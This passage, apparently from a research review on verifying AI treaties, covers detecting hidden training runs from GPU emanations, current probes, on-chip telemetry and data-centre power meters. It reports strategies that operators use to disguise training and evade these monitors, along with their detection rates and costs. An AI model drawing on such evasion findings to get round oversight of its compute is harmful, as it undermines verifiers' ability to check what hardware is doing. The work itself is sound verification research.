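Network cards radiate too, and their signals reflect the timing of the traffic rather than its contents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, put a magnetic probe next to a USB network adapter and tried to classify its traffic as normal web browsing or one of seven kinds of hostile activity, such as flooding and port scanning. They classified about 81% of one-second recordings correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In their scenario, the device's owner installs the probe because software on a compromised machine may give false readings.

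In a training run, processors exchange results after each step, which should produce regular bursts of traffic that a probe might pick up even if the data are encrypted. However, Wang and colleagues tested web traffic on an adapter that carries 1 gigabit per second, while the cards in AI data centres carry several hundred. A verifier who can get this close could also install a network tap, which copies the data passing along a cable, and would learn much more from it.

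### From one processor to a thousand

How much of this would work from outside a data centre? Suppose an observer moves the antenna from 6 metres, the limit of the ModelSpy system, to 100 metres. In free space, the loss is

20 log₁₀(100/6) ≈ 24 dB

so the signal has less than 1/250 of its former power. Walls and metal server cases would weaken it further. The processors themselves may also radiate less than gaming cards, because data-centre GPUs usually have their memory in the same package as the processor, with much shorter connections between the two.

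A larger antenna can make up for distance. The larger of the two antennas that Xiao and colleagues used was a 20 × 20 cm panel. Recovering the 24 dB would take about 280 times that area, which means a dish nearly 4 metres across. A dish that size is conspicuous, but a government could easily afford one.

Interference from the other processors is a harder problem. If a thousand similar GPUs are running unrelated work, their fluctuations don't line up, so their power adds, and the background is about a thousand times (30 dB) stronger than the signal from any one of them. Amplifying the signal or moving closer, from 100 metres to 50, doesn't help, because either one strengthens the signals from all the GPUs together.

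Distance weakens the neighbours' signals by the same amount as the target's, so the 24 dB and the 30 dB do not add up to 54 dB. Suppose that at 6 metres the target GPU's signal is as strong as the receiver's own noise. At 100 metres, the receiver noise is about 280 times stronger than that signal and the neighbours' combined signal is about 1,000 times stronger, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly −31 dB. The 4-metre dish overcomes most of the receiver noise but not the neighbours' interference, so the ratio would still be about −30 dB if the dish received all the GPUs equally.

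In practice, the dish would exclude some of them. The width of its beam at distance R is roughly λR/D, where λ is the wavelength and D the diameter. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so at 100 metres a 4-metre dish covers a strip about 1.5 metres wide, which includes two or three racks of servers and everything in line behind them. Picking out a single server 20 cm high at that distance would take a dish 30 metres across, and even then reflections from steel racks would blur the picture.

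Averaging might help more. A language model goes through nearly the same series of layers for every token. Averaging a thousand identical repetitions, aligned in time, would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 30 dB and take 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second. But the passes vary in length as requests come and go and as conversations get longer. The observer would also have to stay in step with one GPU while its neighbours, which may be running the same model, repeat almost the same pattern at almost the same rate. Averaging would probably work best for a GPU doing something very different from its neighbours.

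The calculation changes if many GPUs work in step, as they do in a large training run. If k of N equally strong GPUs fluctuate together and the rest are independent, the ratio of signal to background is

k² / (N − k)

This gives −30 dB for one GPU in a thousand, as before, and 0 dB when about 31 of the thousand are in step. A large training run could therefore stand out at a distance where a single server would not.

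However, only the activity that the GPUs have in common stands out. Training steps last about a second in the facility model described earlier and line up across all the GPUs in the run. Individual layers may last less than a millisecond, and small timing differences between GPUs would blur them. Large runs also often assign different layers to different GPUs, so the GPUs are doing different things at the same moment. An observer might therefore detect the rhythm of the training steps but would learn little about the neural network's architecture. A power meter at the site's supply could pick up the same rhythm without a large antenna.

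### What a verifier needs to know about the model

A verifier mostly needs to recognise a known model, which is easier than recovering an unknown architecture or a model's parameters. The operator declares which model is running, and the verifier checks whether the signal matches that model. If the operator cooperates, the verifier can first record the model on the same chips and software, which avoids ModelSpy's main weakness on unfamiliar equipment. The sensor would have to be close to the hardware, like the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clipped around a GPU's supply cables.

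Recognizing a network for verification is still harder than choosing among ten networks, because the classifier must also be able to output "none of these" and must rarely do so when the operator is honest. If it wrongly rejected the declared model in 1% of checks, a facility with 10,000 GPUs, each checked once a day, would produce 100 false alarms daily. Repeating doubtful checks would help only if the errors were independent, and a software update that changed the signal would cause the same error every time.

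Recovering the architecture after a mismatch could show what the GPUs are running instead. But the verifier may not need this, since a mismatch is already reason to ask the operator for an explanation. The operator may also regard the architecture as a trade secret and refuse any sensor that could reveal it.

A verifier may need to know whether a model's parameters have changed, but does not need to recover them. A fine-tuned model can behave very differently from the original while having the same architecture, and so almost the same pattern of layers. Recognizing a model by its layer pattern, or even reconstructing its architecture perfectly, would therefore not reveal that a fine-tuned version had replaced the original.

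Detecting that a parameter has changed should be much easier than recovering its value. In one test from 25 cm, Horvath and colleagues could statistically distinguish recordings in which a single parameter stayed fixed from those in which it varied, but they needed 300,000 recordings to do it. Fine-tuning can change many parameters at once, which might make the difference easier to detect, but they did not test this.

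The experiments on neural networks also all took their recordings during inference, but to check compliance with an agreement that limits the training of large models, verifiers would first need to determine whether the GPUs are training at all.

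## Telling training from inference with a current probe on one processor

In an experiment published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a verifier with only a probe on a GPU's supply cable can tell that the GPU is training. They assumed that the operator controls everything that runs on the GPU. When nobody was trying to hide anything, their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart 97% of the time. It was less accurate against one kind of disguise, and they tested only one GPU.

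### The probe and the recordings

The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of fine windings that closes around a cable. A changing current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil:

v = M × dI/dt

M is a constant that depends on the coil, and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time to recover the current.

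A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe cannot measure it. The probe Gargiulo and Kulp used responds to frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it records fluctuations in the current rather than the GPU's total power draw. Slower changes, such as the rhythm of training steps, still show up indirectly because the fast ripple on the current gets stronger and weaker as the GPU's workload changes.

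They put the probe around all the positive wires of the cable that feeds an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-centre card with 141 GB of memory. Kimpson, who later used the same type of card and probe, points out that this misses any current the card draws through its slot in the computer. The missed share is probably small, since a standard slot supplies at most 75 watts and the card can use 600.

Each recording lasted five seconds at about ten million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing four things:

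- inference
- full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a small added set
- gradient accumulation, which processes several batches of examples before each update.

Ten recordings of each combination gave 680. Another 250 came from twenty-five non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms, copying memory and sitting idle, for a total of 930. Some of the non-AI workloads were large matrix multiplications, which are hard to tell from AI because a neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices.

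### How the classifier decides

Software reduces each recording to 30 numbers, called features, and the classifier uses these instead of the 50 million readings. Most features describe how the signal's power is divided among frequencies, and the rest describe its timing, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the overall strength of the signal, so the classifier can't simply learn that training draws more current.

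A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classifies the features. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than a certain share of the power lies below 2 kHz. Each is built from a different random sample of the recordings, and the forest outputs the class that most trees predict. Gargiulo and Kulp used two forests in sequence. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second classifies the AI work as training or inference.

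Ten recordings of the same model doing the same thing are nearly identical, so if the classifier were fitted to nine of them, recognising the tenth would show very little. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore divided the models into five groups, fitted the classifier to four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested.

### Accuracy and F1

The classifier's accuracy, the share of recordings it labeled correctly, was 96.6%, or about 32 mistakes in 930. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. Training made up 510 of the recordings, so a classifier that always output "training" would be 55% accurate.

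The F1 score corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of recordings with that label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The classifier that labels everything "training" has an F1 of 0.71 for training and zero for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.24. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier scored 0.955, so it must have recognized the smaller classes too.

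### Why the optimizer update stands out

During the forward and backward passes, the GPU uses each number it fetches from memory many times. During the optimizer update, it uses each number only briefly and then has to fetch the next. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and uses Adam, a common optimizer. For every parameter, Adam reads four numbers and writes three back. At two bytes each, that is 14 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB in total. The H200's memory can move 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes at least

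112 GB / 4,800 GB per second ≈ 23 milliseconds

The arithmetic alone would take only a few milliseconds, so the GPU's arithmetic units spend most of the update waiting for data, which produces the dip in power described earlier.

A fast sensor adds little, partly because a pause of 20 milliseconds is long by electronic standards. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, frequencies above 20 kHz held about 1.5% of the signal's power during the update and less than 0.5% during inference and the other phases of training. The phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Capacitors on the card probably also weaken the high frequencies, since they supply very brief surges of current locally and smooth the current in the cable.

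The method doesn't need expensive electronics. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. That rate is slightly below the 44,100 readings a second stored on a music CD. Accuracy was lower, at 92.1%, with twice as many readings, so differences of a couple of points are probably noise. However, a facility meter that takes ten readings a second could miss the update entirely, and anyone relying on it would have to look for other signs of training.

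### Disguised training

An operator can try to disguise training as inference by changing how it runs. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four such strategies in 680 more recordings. The table shows how often three versions of the classifier still recognised the disguised runs as training. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over the seventeen models. For the three easier strategies, each range runs from the lowest limit of the three intervals to the highest.

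| Recordings used to fit the classifier | Undisguised training | Three easier strategies | Hardest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 94–100% | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| Undisguised work and the other three strategies | 100% | 99–100% | 48–88% |
| Undisguised work and all four strategies, tested on new models | 100% | 100% | 86–100% |

The middle row is the most relevant to a verifier because a verifier can prepare for known disguises but may face a new one. Against the hardest strategy, the classifier might do only slightly better than chance.

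Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the optimizer update directly. The classifier's features describe the whole five seconds, so a short event hardly affects them. The rule checks for a single brief dip with mostly low-frequency content and changes the classification to training if there is one. This raised detection of the hardest strategy to 98–100%, even when the classifier hadn't been trained on that strategy.

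They set the rule's threshold so that the rule caused no extra false alarms on the undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold on only some of those recordings and tested the rule on the rest, it raised the false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. A day has 17,280 five-second windows, so the rule alone would add over 400 false flags per GPU per day. A verifier would have to require several flags in a row before taking them seriously.

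Disguising the training also reduced its speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. A job that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98. The delay might make cheating pointless for a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted a secret model badly enough could accept it or use more chips.

Fitting the classifier to disguised training may also make it mistake other work for training. Kimpson rebuilt two of the classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to his own recordings. The version fitted only to undisguised work missed one of three hidden training runs completely, while the version fitted to disguised training caught all three. But the second version also labelled every window of prompt reading (prefill) as training, compared with 2.4% for the first. Differences in method may explain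 some of this, since Kimpson's version reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

### Comparing the signal with declared work

In Kimpson's approach, published in November 2026, the verifier fits a model only to recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different, so the method doesn't require examples of training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, also explores this kind of one-class check, using power readings from a single GPU.

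Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. He then ran the check as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

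The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of that time. It raised none during that half-hour, which is too short to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. A real inference service would also vary much more than one small model does, and the verifier would have to record every kind of work the operator declares.

The recordings of declared work also have to be genuine. When about 5% of the windows used to set the alarm threshold were really training, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely. It still flagged ordinary training and gave no other sign of a fault, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recording being made and should spread it over several days. With a reference taken from a few minutes of one session, the monitor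 wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

An alarm from this check means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The cause could be secret training, a physics simulation or a mistake in the paperwork, so an inspector would still have to find out which.

### Reading the processor's own telemetry

A GPU already measures much of what a verifier wants to know. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, classified workloads using nine readings that NVIDIA's management software (NVML) provides once a second. These include power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer, but not the model's parameters or data. Collecting them requires no new hardware and doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

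Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to servers with eight data-centre cards. Their classifier, also a random forest, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. This is close to Gargiulo and Kulp's 97%, but the task had two possible answers instead of three. When they left one type of GPU out of the classifier's training data and tested on it, accuracy stayed above 99%. This makes it more plausible that a classifier for the current probe would also work on other cards, but that still needs to be tested.

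The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of windows without training, which would matter a great deal in a facility where training is rare. Suppose that 1% of windows contain training and the classifier catches 98.9% of them, as it did in the experiment. The share of alarms that are correct is then

0.01 × 0.989 / (0.01 × 0.989 + 0.99 × 0.031) ≈ 24%

so about three alarms in four would be false. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, but most of their runs were training. They note that a regulator can move the threshold, trading missed training for fewer false alarms.

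They also tried harder than Gargiulo and Kulp to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise and refitted the classifier after each round. It averaged 92.2% accuracy against a family it had not seen. In the worst case, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, its detection rate was only 42.6%. Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest strategy is similar, and they credit their better result to the probe's faster readings. The faster readings may be the reason, but Gargiulo and Kulp describe no test in which the evader had studied the classifier.

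Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader with this knowledge as a disaster, equivalent to someone infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A LessWrong post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, argues that verifiers should normally assume the evader has this knowledge. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, so neither would have to steal it. This seems right for a treaty, though less so for a cloud company that monitors its customers. The post suggests publishing the method but keeping secret when and where the verifier measures.

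Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect training to remain detectable. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference. But a verifier can use this difference only if it knows how many tokens the GPU processed, which a power reading doesn't show. In a separate test, 35% of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training, so the classifier also needs patterns over time.

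### Who controls the readings

All these results assume that the telemetry is real, and even a perfect classifier could not make up for readings faked by the operator. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working system would need. The chip has to provide readings that the operator can't alter, a hardware key has to sign them on their way to the verifier, and the computer has to check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

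NVIDIA's recent chips offer confidential computing, which shields a job's data from the computer's owner, and attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own state. According to the LessWrong post, neither protects the telemetry yet. Kimpson and colleagues also write that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring software do not exist yet.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for evidence in the GPU's timing and memory behaviour that would still be valid without such protections. Kimpson and colleagues object that tests of this kind still run on the operator's own hardware.

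An outside sensor could also check the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug costing about $20 and compared the power at the wall with the GPU's own readings over 49 workloads. For ordinary work, each extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. But some of the disguises kept the computer's main processor so busy that the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug measured this extra power, which the GPU's telemetry did not include.

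Rahman now plans to add external sensors. His funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, describes a test rig of consumer graphics cards with a Rogowski coil, microphones, magnetic sensors and a thermal camera. With this rig, he could directly compare several emanations from the same computation, which none of the experiments so far allows.

### Catching cryptocurrency miners

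Security researchers were using emanations to protect devices well before anyone proposed using them to verify AI treaties. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2015 to monitor devices through their physical signals, and a 2019 system that checks the software on small embedded devices from their radio emissions.

The closest precedent is detecting cryptojacking, in which an intruder uses someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency. MagTracer, a 2023 system by several of the researchers who later built ModelSpy, detects it from a GPU's magnetic leakage. Other researchers have used a processor's performance counters to find hidden mining. Rahman and Tajdari note that these researchers expected that miners could escape notice by working more slowly but would earn less. Disguised training involves the same trade-off between avoiding detection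 and getting work done.

In cryptojacking, however, the computer's owner wants to catch the intruder and will put the sensor wherever it works best. Inspectors under an arms-control agreement can't count on that help, because the owner is the suspect.

### From one card to a training cluster

Gargiulo and Kulp's models fit on a single card, but developers train the largest models on many thousands of GPUs. Large runs often divide the optimizer update among the GPUs, so each changes only its own share of the parameters, which could weaken the signal the probe relies on. If 10,000 GPUs shared a trillion parameters equally, each would update 100 million. At 14 bytes per parameter, the update would take about 0.3 milliseconds, compared with 23 in the example above. A rule that looks for a dip of about 20 milliseconds would probably miss such a short dip.

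A large run would have other recognisable pauses, though, because the GPUs stop to exchange results. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training when it ran on several GPUs in one server, and they suggest that the traffic between GPUs gives an evader more to hide. They did not test runs across several servers, and nobody has shown whether the current probe would match that detection rate.

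The inference that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was also simpler than in a commercial service. The GPU processed prompts in a continuous loop and never generated an answer. In a real service, requests arrive irregularly, and generating answers takes much of the time. Kimpson tested answer generation, and the classifiers he rebuilt never mistook it for training, but he used only one very small model.

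Then there is the number of probes. A verifier could monitor a random sample of GPUs instead of all of them. If 5% of the GPUs were secretly training and every probe on one of them detected it, 59 probes would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one detection:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

But the operator can see where the probes are and run the secret job elsewhere. To prevent this, the verifier would need access to every server to fit probes to most of the GPUs, and would have to keep secret which probes it was reading.

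## Detecting a training run from a data centre's power meter

A meter on a data centre's main supply cable measures all the GPUs together, so the verifier doesn't have to choose which ones to probe. It misses nearly all the detail that a probe on one card picks up, including the brief dip of the optimizer update, but it can still detect the iteration cadence, the rhythm of thousands of GPUs computing and pausing together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of data centres and found that a meter taking two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data. They had no recordings from a real training cluster to test this on, and the few measurements that companies and utilities have published only partly agree with the simulation.

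### Thousands of GPUs in step

Each GPU in a training run works on a different batch of examples, so the GPUs exchange and average their results after every step. Otherwise, they would end up with different models. A GPU runs close to its maximum power while it computes, but draws less during the exchange because much of it is idle until data arrives.

Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study whether AI data centres could destabilise the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues use Ko and Zhu's model. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

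As with radio leakage, GPUs that work in step stand out from unrelated noise. With 10,000 of them, the amplitude of the training rhythm grows by a factor of 100 relative to that noise. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the power draw of a single NVIDIA A100 by only about 0.4%, partly because a lone card does not have to wait for others.

Inference also makes power fluctuate. Li and Li (2025), in *AI Load Dynamics*, recorded the current of a consumer graphics card, which rose from a low level to 20–25 amps in under 200 milliseconds when a request arrived. But requests arrive irregularly. A power spectrum shows how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. A regular cycle produces a narrow peak in the spectrum, called a line, at its repetition rate, while irregular requests spread their power over many frequencies.

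Ko and Zhu left inference out of their model because they expected it to be small and to run elsewhere. Kimpson and colleagues therefore wrote their own inference model, which consists mainly of random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz. They deliberately made this noise strong by treating the whole service as one server, although the noise from many independent servers would partly cancel. In their example, inference fluctuates more than training in the frequency range they search, but the inference peaks stand out about ten times less. They haven't checked the inference model against measurements.

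### Why a fixed-frequency test fails

The cadence of training steps is harder to find because it varies. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the entire run. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study of large clusters in which such faults reduced speed by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours.

They compared their detector with two standard tests that look for a spectral line at a fixed frequency. One finds the highest peak in a spectrum averaged over 51-second segments. These segments can separate frequencies about 0.02 Hz apart, so a cadence that drifts by 0.1 Hz spreads its power over several neighbouring frequencies, which lowers the peak. This test detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with a typical drift of 0.1 Hz, and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

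The other test looks for a line whose frequency stays exactly constant for the full five minutes, and it never detected more than 3% of runs. In the model, the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%. This alone makes a line at 1 Hz about 0.06 Hz wide, more than twice the width the test can handle.

### The Viterbi tracker

A short recording gives the line less time to move, but it is also noisier. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues use gets around this by joining up many short recordings. Engineers developed the method for passive sonar, where a listener follows a tone whose frequency slowly changes, and physicists later used it to search for gravitational waves. It has three steps:

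1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, and calculate the power spectrum of every frame. A 16-second frame separates frequencies 1/16 = 0.0625 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Divide the power in each bin by the median of the 23 bins in that frame, and take the logarithm. This prevents a change in the site's total power from looking like a line.
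3. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that collects the most power without jumping around.

If S is the power in bin k of frame j and S̃ the median for that frame, the second step gives

L(k, j) = ln(S(k, j) / S̃(j))

and the score of the best path is

V = (1/36) × max [ΣL − λ × Σ|change in bin|]

The first sum adds L along the path, and the second adds the number of bins the path moves between frames. The penalty λ is 1 per bin.

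Suppose the training line is ten times stronger than the median, so that L = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If the line moves by one bin, following it adds 1.3 to the path's score after a penalty of 1. Moving to an equally strong noise peak five bins away would incur a penalty of 5, which exceeds the 2.3 gained, so the best path excludes it. The detector can follow a clear line that drifts by about one bin per frame, or 0.008 Hz per second.

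There are 23³⁶ possible paths, about 10⁴⁹. The Viterbi algorithm, after which the tracker is named, finds the best one without trying them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path ending in each bin. For each of the 35 moves between frames, it compares 23 possible previous bins for each of the 23 current bins, which makes about 18,500 comparisons in total.

Pure noise also gets a positive score, because the search picks out the bins that happen to be strong. An example trace of inference scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, so that only 1% of simulated data centres without a large training run would exceed it. Each of these data centres still had four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak computing power. The detector therefore has to distinguish one large run from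 several small ones, as an agreement limiting large runs would require.

### Detection rates and the minimum meter

When nothing was done to conceal the training runs, the tracker detected all of them at cadence drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. An idealised test, given the average spectrum of each kind of data centre in advance, detected every run, so the tracker uses nearly all the available information. The 1% false-alarm rate is less certain because it is based on only 200 traces with no training run. Two of them exceeded the threshold, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

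These results assume a meter that takes 20 instantaneous readings a second. Real meters often average the power over a short window, which weakens fast fluctuations. An average over τ seconds keeps a fraction

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of the amplitude of a fluctuation at frequency f. For a cadence of 0.9 Hz, a 0.5-second window keeps 0.988/1.414 ≈ 70%. A 1-second window keeps only 0.309/2.827 ≈ 11%, because it contains nearly a complete cycle and the high and low phases cancel. The same window keeps 86% of a fluctuation at 0.3 Hz. Slow background fluctuations therefore survive almost intact, and the line sinks below them.

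| Readings per second | Averaging window | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | None | Nearly 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 s | 94% |
| 20 | 1 s | 32% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |

Like the camera in the crisp-bag test, a meter needs at least two readings per cycle to measure a frequency correctly. At two readings a second, anything above 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency, so a cadence of 1.2 Hz shows up at 0.8 Hz. The tracker can still find the line there. But many instruments filter out frequencies they can't measure correctly, and a meter with such a filter would need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the range up to 1.7 Hz.

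Leaving out the filter could also cause false alarms. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a 14.7–14.8 Hz oscillation that came from a data-centre area in Virginia and lasted about two hours. The facility's owner traced it to the backup power equipment. An unfiltered meter taking two readings a second would show this oscillation at 0.7–0.8 Hz, in the middle of the range where the tracker looks for training. Averaging over half a second would reduce it to about 4% of its amplitude. Taking ten readings a second would be safer, because the oscillation would appear at 4.7 Hz or above.

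Utilities already monitor the grid with instruments fast enough for this, called phasor measurement units, which commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) found them highly effective for slow oscillations, between about 0.1 and 2 Hz. The sensor is ordinary technology, but a verifier would still want its own tamper-evident meter.

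### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest facility would trigger

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

alarms a day. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 94%. A single alarm is therefore nearly worthless as evidence that the facility broke an agreement.

Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows into one decision about the whole run. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows from data centres without a large run. If p is the share that scored at least as high (counting the new window itself), they convert it into a measure of evidence

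e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the values of e from successive windows. For an honest facility, e averages 1, so the product rarely grows large. Kimpson and colleagues raise the alarm when it exceeds 1,000. For independent windows, the chance that an honest facility ever reaches this level is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches.

An ordinary window with p = 0.5 gives e ≈ 0.71 and shrinks the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 gives e ≈ 35, and two in a row give about 1,250, so an obvious training run could set off the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, the test gave three false alarms.

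But the simulated training runs began at the same time as the test. At an honest facility, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window, which leaves it at around 10⁻²⁴ after a day. A training run that started at that point would need at least 18 top-scoring windows, or an hour and a half, to bring the product above 1,000, and a disguised run could take much longer. The verifier could restart the test every day, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With 100 facilities and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day at each, the verifier would get a false alarm about every ten days.

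At a real facility, the windows may not be independent. If a new cooling controller cycled once a second, every window would score high, and multiplying the evidence across windows would make a false detection look nearly certain.

### What concealment costs

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight strategies that an operator might use to hide a training run, most of them at several strengths, for a total of 46 cases. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of them, whereas some strategies hid up to 88% of windows from both fixed-frequency tests. Two strategies caused the tracker serious trouble:

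| Windows hidden | Runs detected within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |

Neither strategy slowed the GPUs down, but the models learned less from the same amount of computation. On the same chips, a training run that normally takes 30 days would take about 58 days with the faster strategy and 110 days with the slower one. The faster strategy is also harder to detect, so an informed operator would have no reason to choose the other.

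Most of the 13% of simulated runs that went undetected for a day would have stayed undetected indefinitely, because the evidence did not accumulate on average for 25 of the 200 runs. A more elaborate detector, which adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of taking the best one, raised detection of the cheaper strategy only from 28% to 36% of windows.

The overhead estimates come from training a language model with only 30 million parameters on a single A100. When Kimpson and colleagues improved the training settings for the strategy with the lower overhead, its overhead fell from 93% to 81%. For the other strategy, a standard formula predicted an overhead of 163%, but they measured 267%. Nobody knows what the overhead would be for a model thousands of times larger. Even an overhead of 93% might not deter a determined government.

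### Other loads with a training-like rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power draw, which things other than training can also cause. To test this, Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, all of which separated training from inference perfectly in the simulation. They then tried five loads that weren't training, including a scientific calculation with a similar cycle, a power controller that switched 0.4 times a second, and an inference service whose requests arrived in regular waves. Every classifier labelled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

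At least one of these is realistic. The A100 they measured had a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, caused by the card's own power management. This should matter less in a large facility, because the controllers of separate cards aren't synchronised. Bulk inference is probably a bigger problem, because when an operator runs a model over a large, fixed set of documents, many servers may repeat similar batches at a steady rate.

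A verifier could keep a list of harmless spectral lines for each facility, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors. But making the list would require access to the hardware, and ignoring the listed frequencies would leave gaps in the monitoring. One of the five loads carried out every step of training and then threw away the result. Its power draw was the same as that of real training, so no power meter, however good, could tell the two apart.

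An operator hiding a large training run has no reason to imitate one, but the tracker could flag an honest operator by accident, and an inspector would again have to find the cause. An inspector would also have to do this where an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, because the tracker may find their lines too, and the height of a line is a poor guide to the size of the run.

### Power records from real data centres

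The best public evidence that the rhythm exists at scale is *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. It shows the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100 processors swinging up and down regularly, with most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. This range includes the 0.5–1.5 Hz in the simulation, although the recording comes from the racks and not from the site's supply.

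*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record from the grid side. Mishra and others at Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, investigated power swings of 10–15 MW that looked like a network fault after a line outage in July 2025, and traced them to the normal operation of a 100 MW data centre. They then reviewed about a year of data. The load had cycled at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024. The 0.4 Hz cycle that caused the alarm appeared nearly a year after the site opened, but the most common rate was 0.2 Hz. Each pattern lasted for days, and at times the frequencies drifted continuously.

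This looks a lot like the signal the tracker is meant to find, and the swings are large enough, at 10–15% of the site's rated power compared with about 21% of peak power for the large run in the simulated data centre. However, Mishra and colleagues don't say what the computers were doing, so we can't tell from the record whether the cycles came from training. The tracker's range also seems too narrow, since the most common cycle is below its lower limit of 0.3 Hz.

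A rough calculation shows why a large run might cycle this slowly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, each step uses 16 million tokens, and 16,000 GPUs each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. One step then takes

(6 × 4×10¹¹ × 1.6×10⁷) / (16,000 × 4×10¹⁴) = 6 seconds

which is a cadence of 0.17 Hz. With 100,000 GPUs and the same number of tokens, a step would take about one second. Choukse and colleagues likewise report that the power drops may come more than once a second or only once every tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job.

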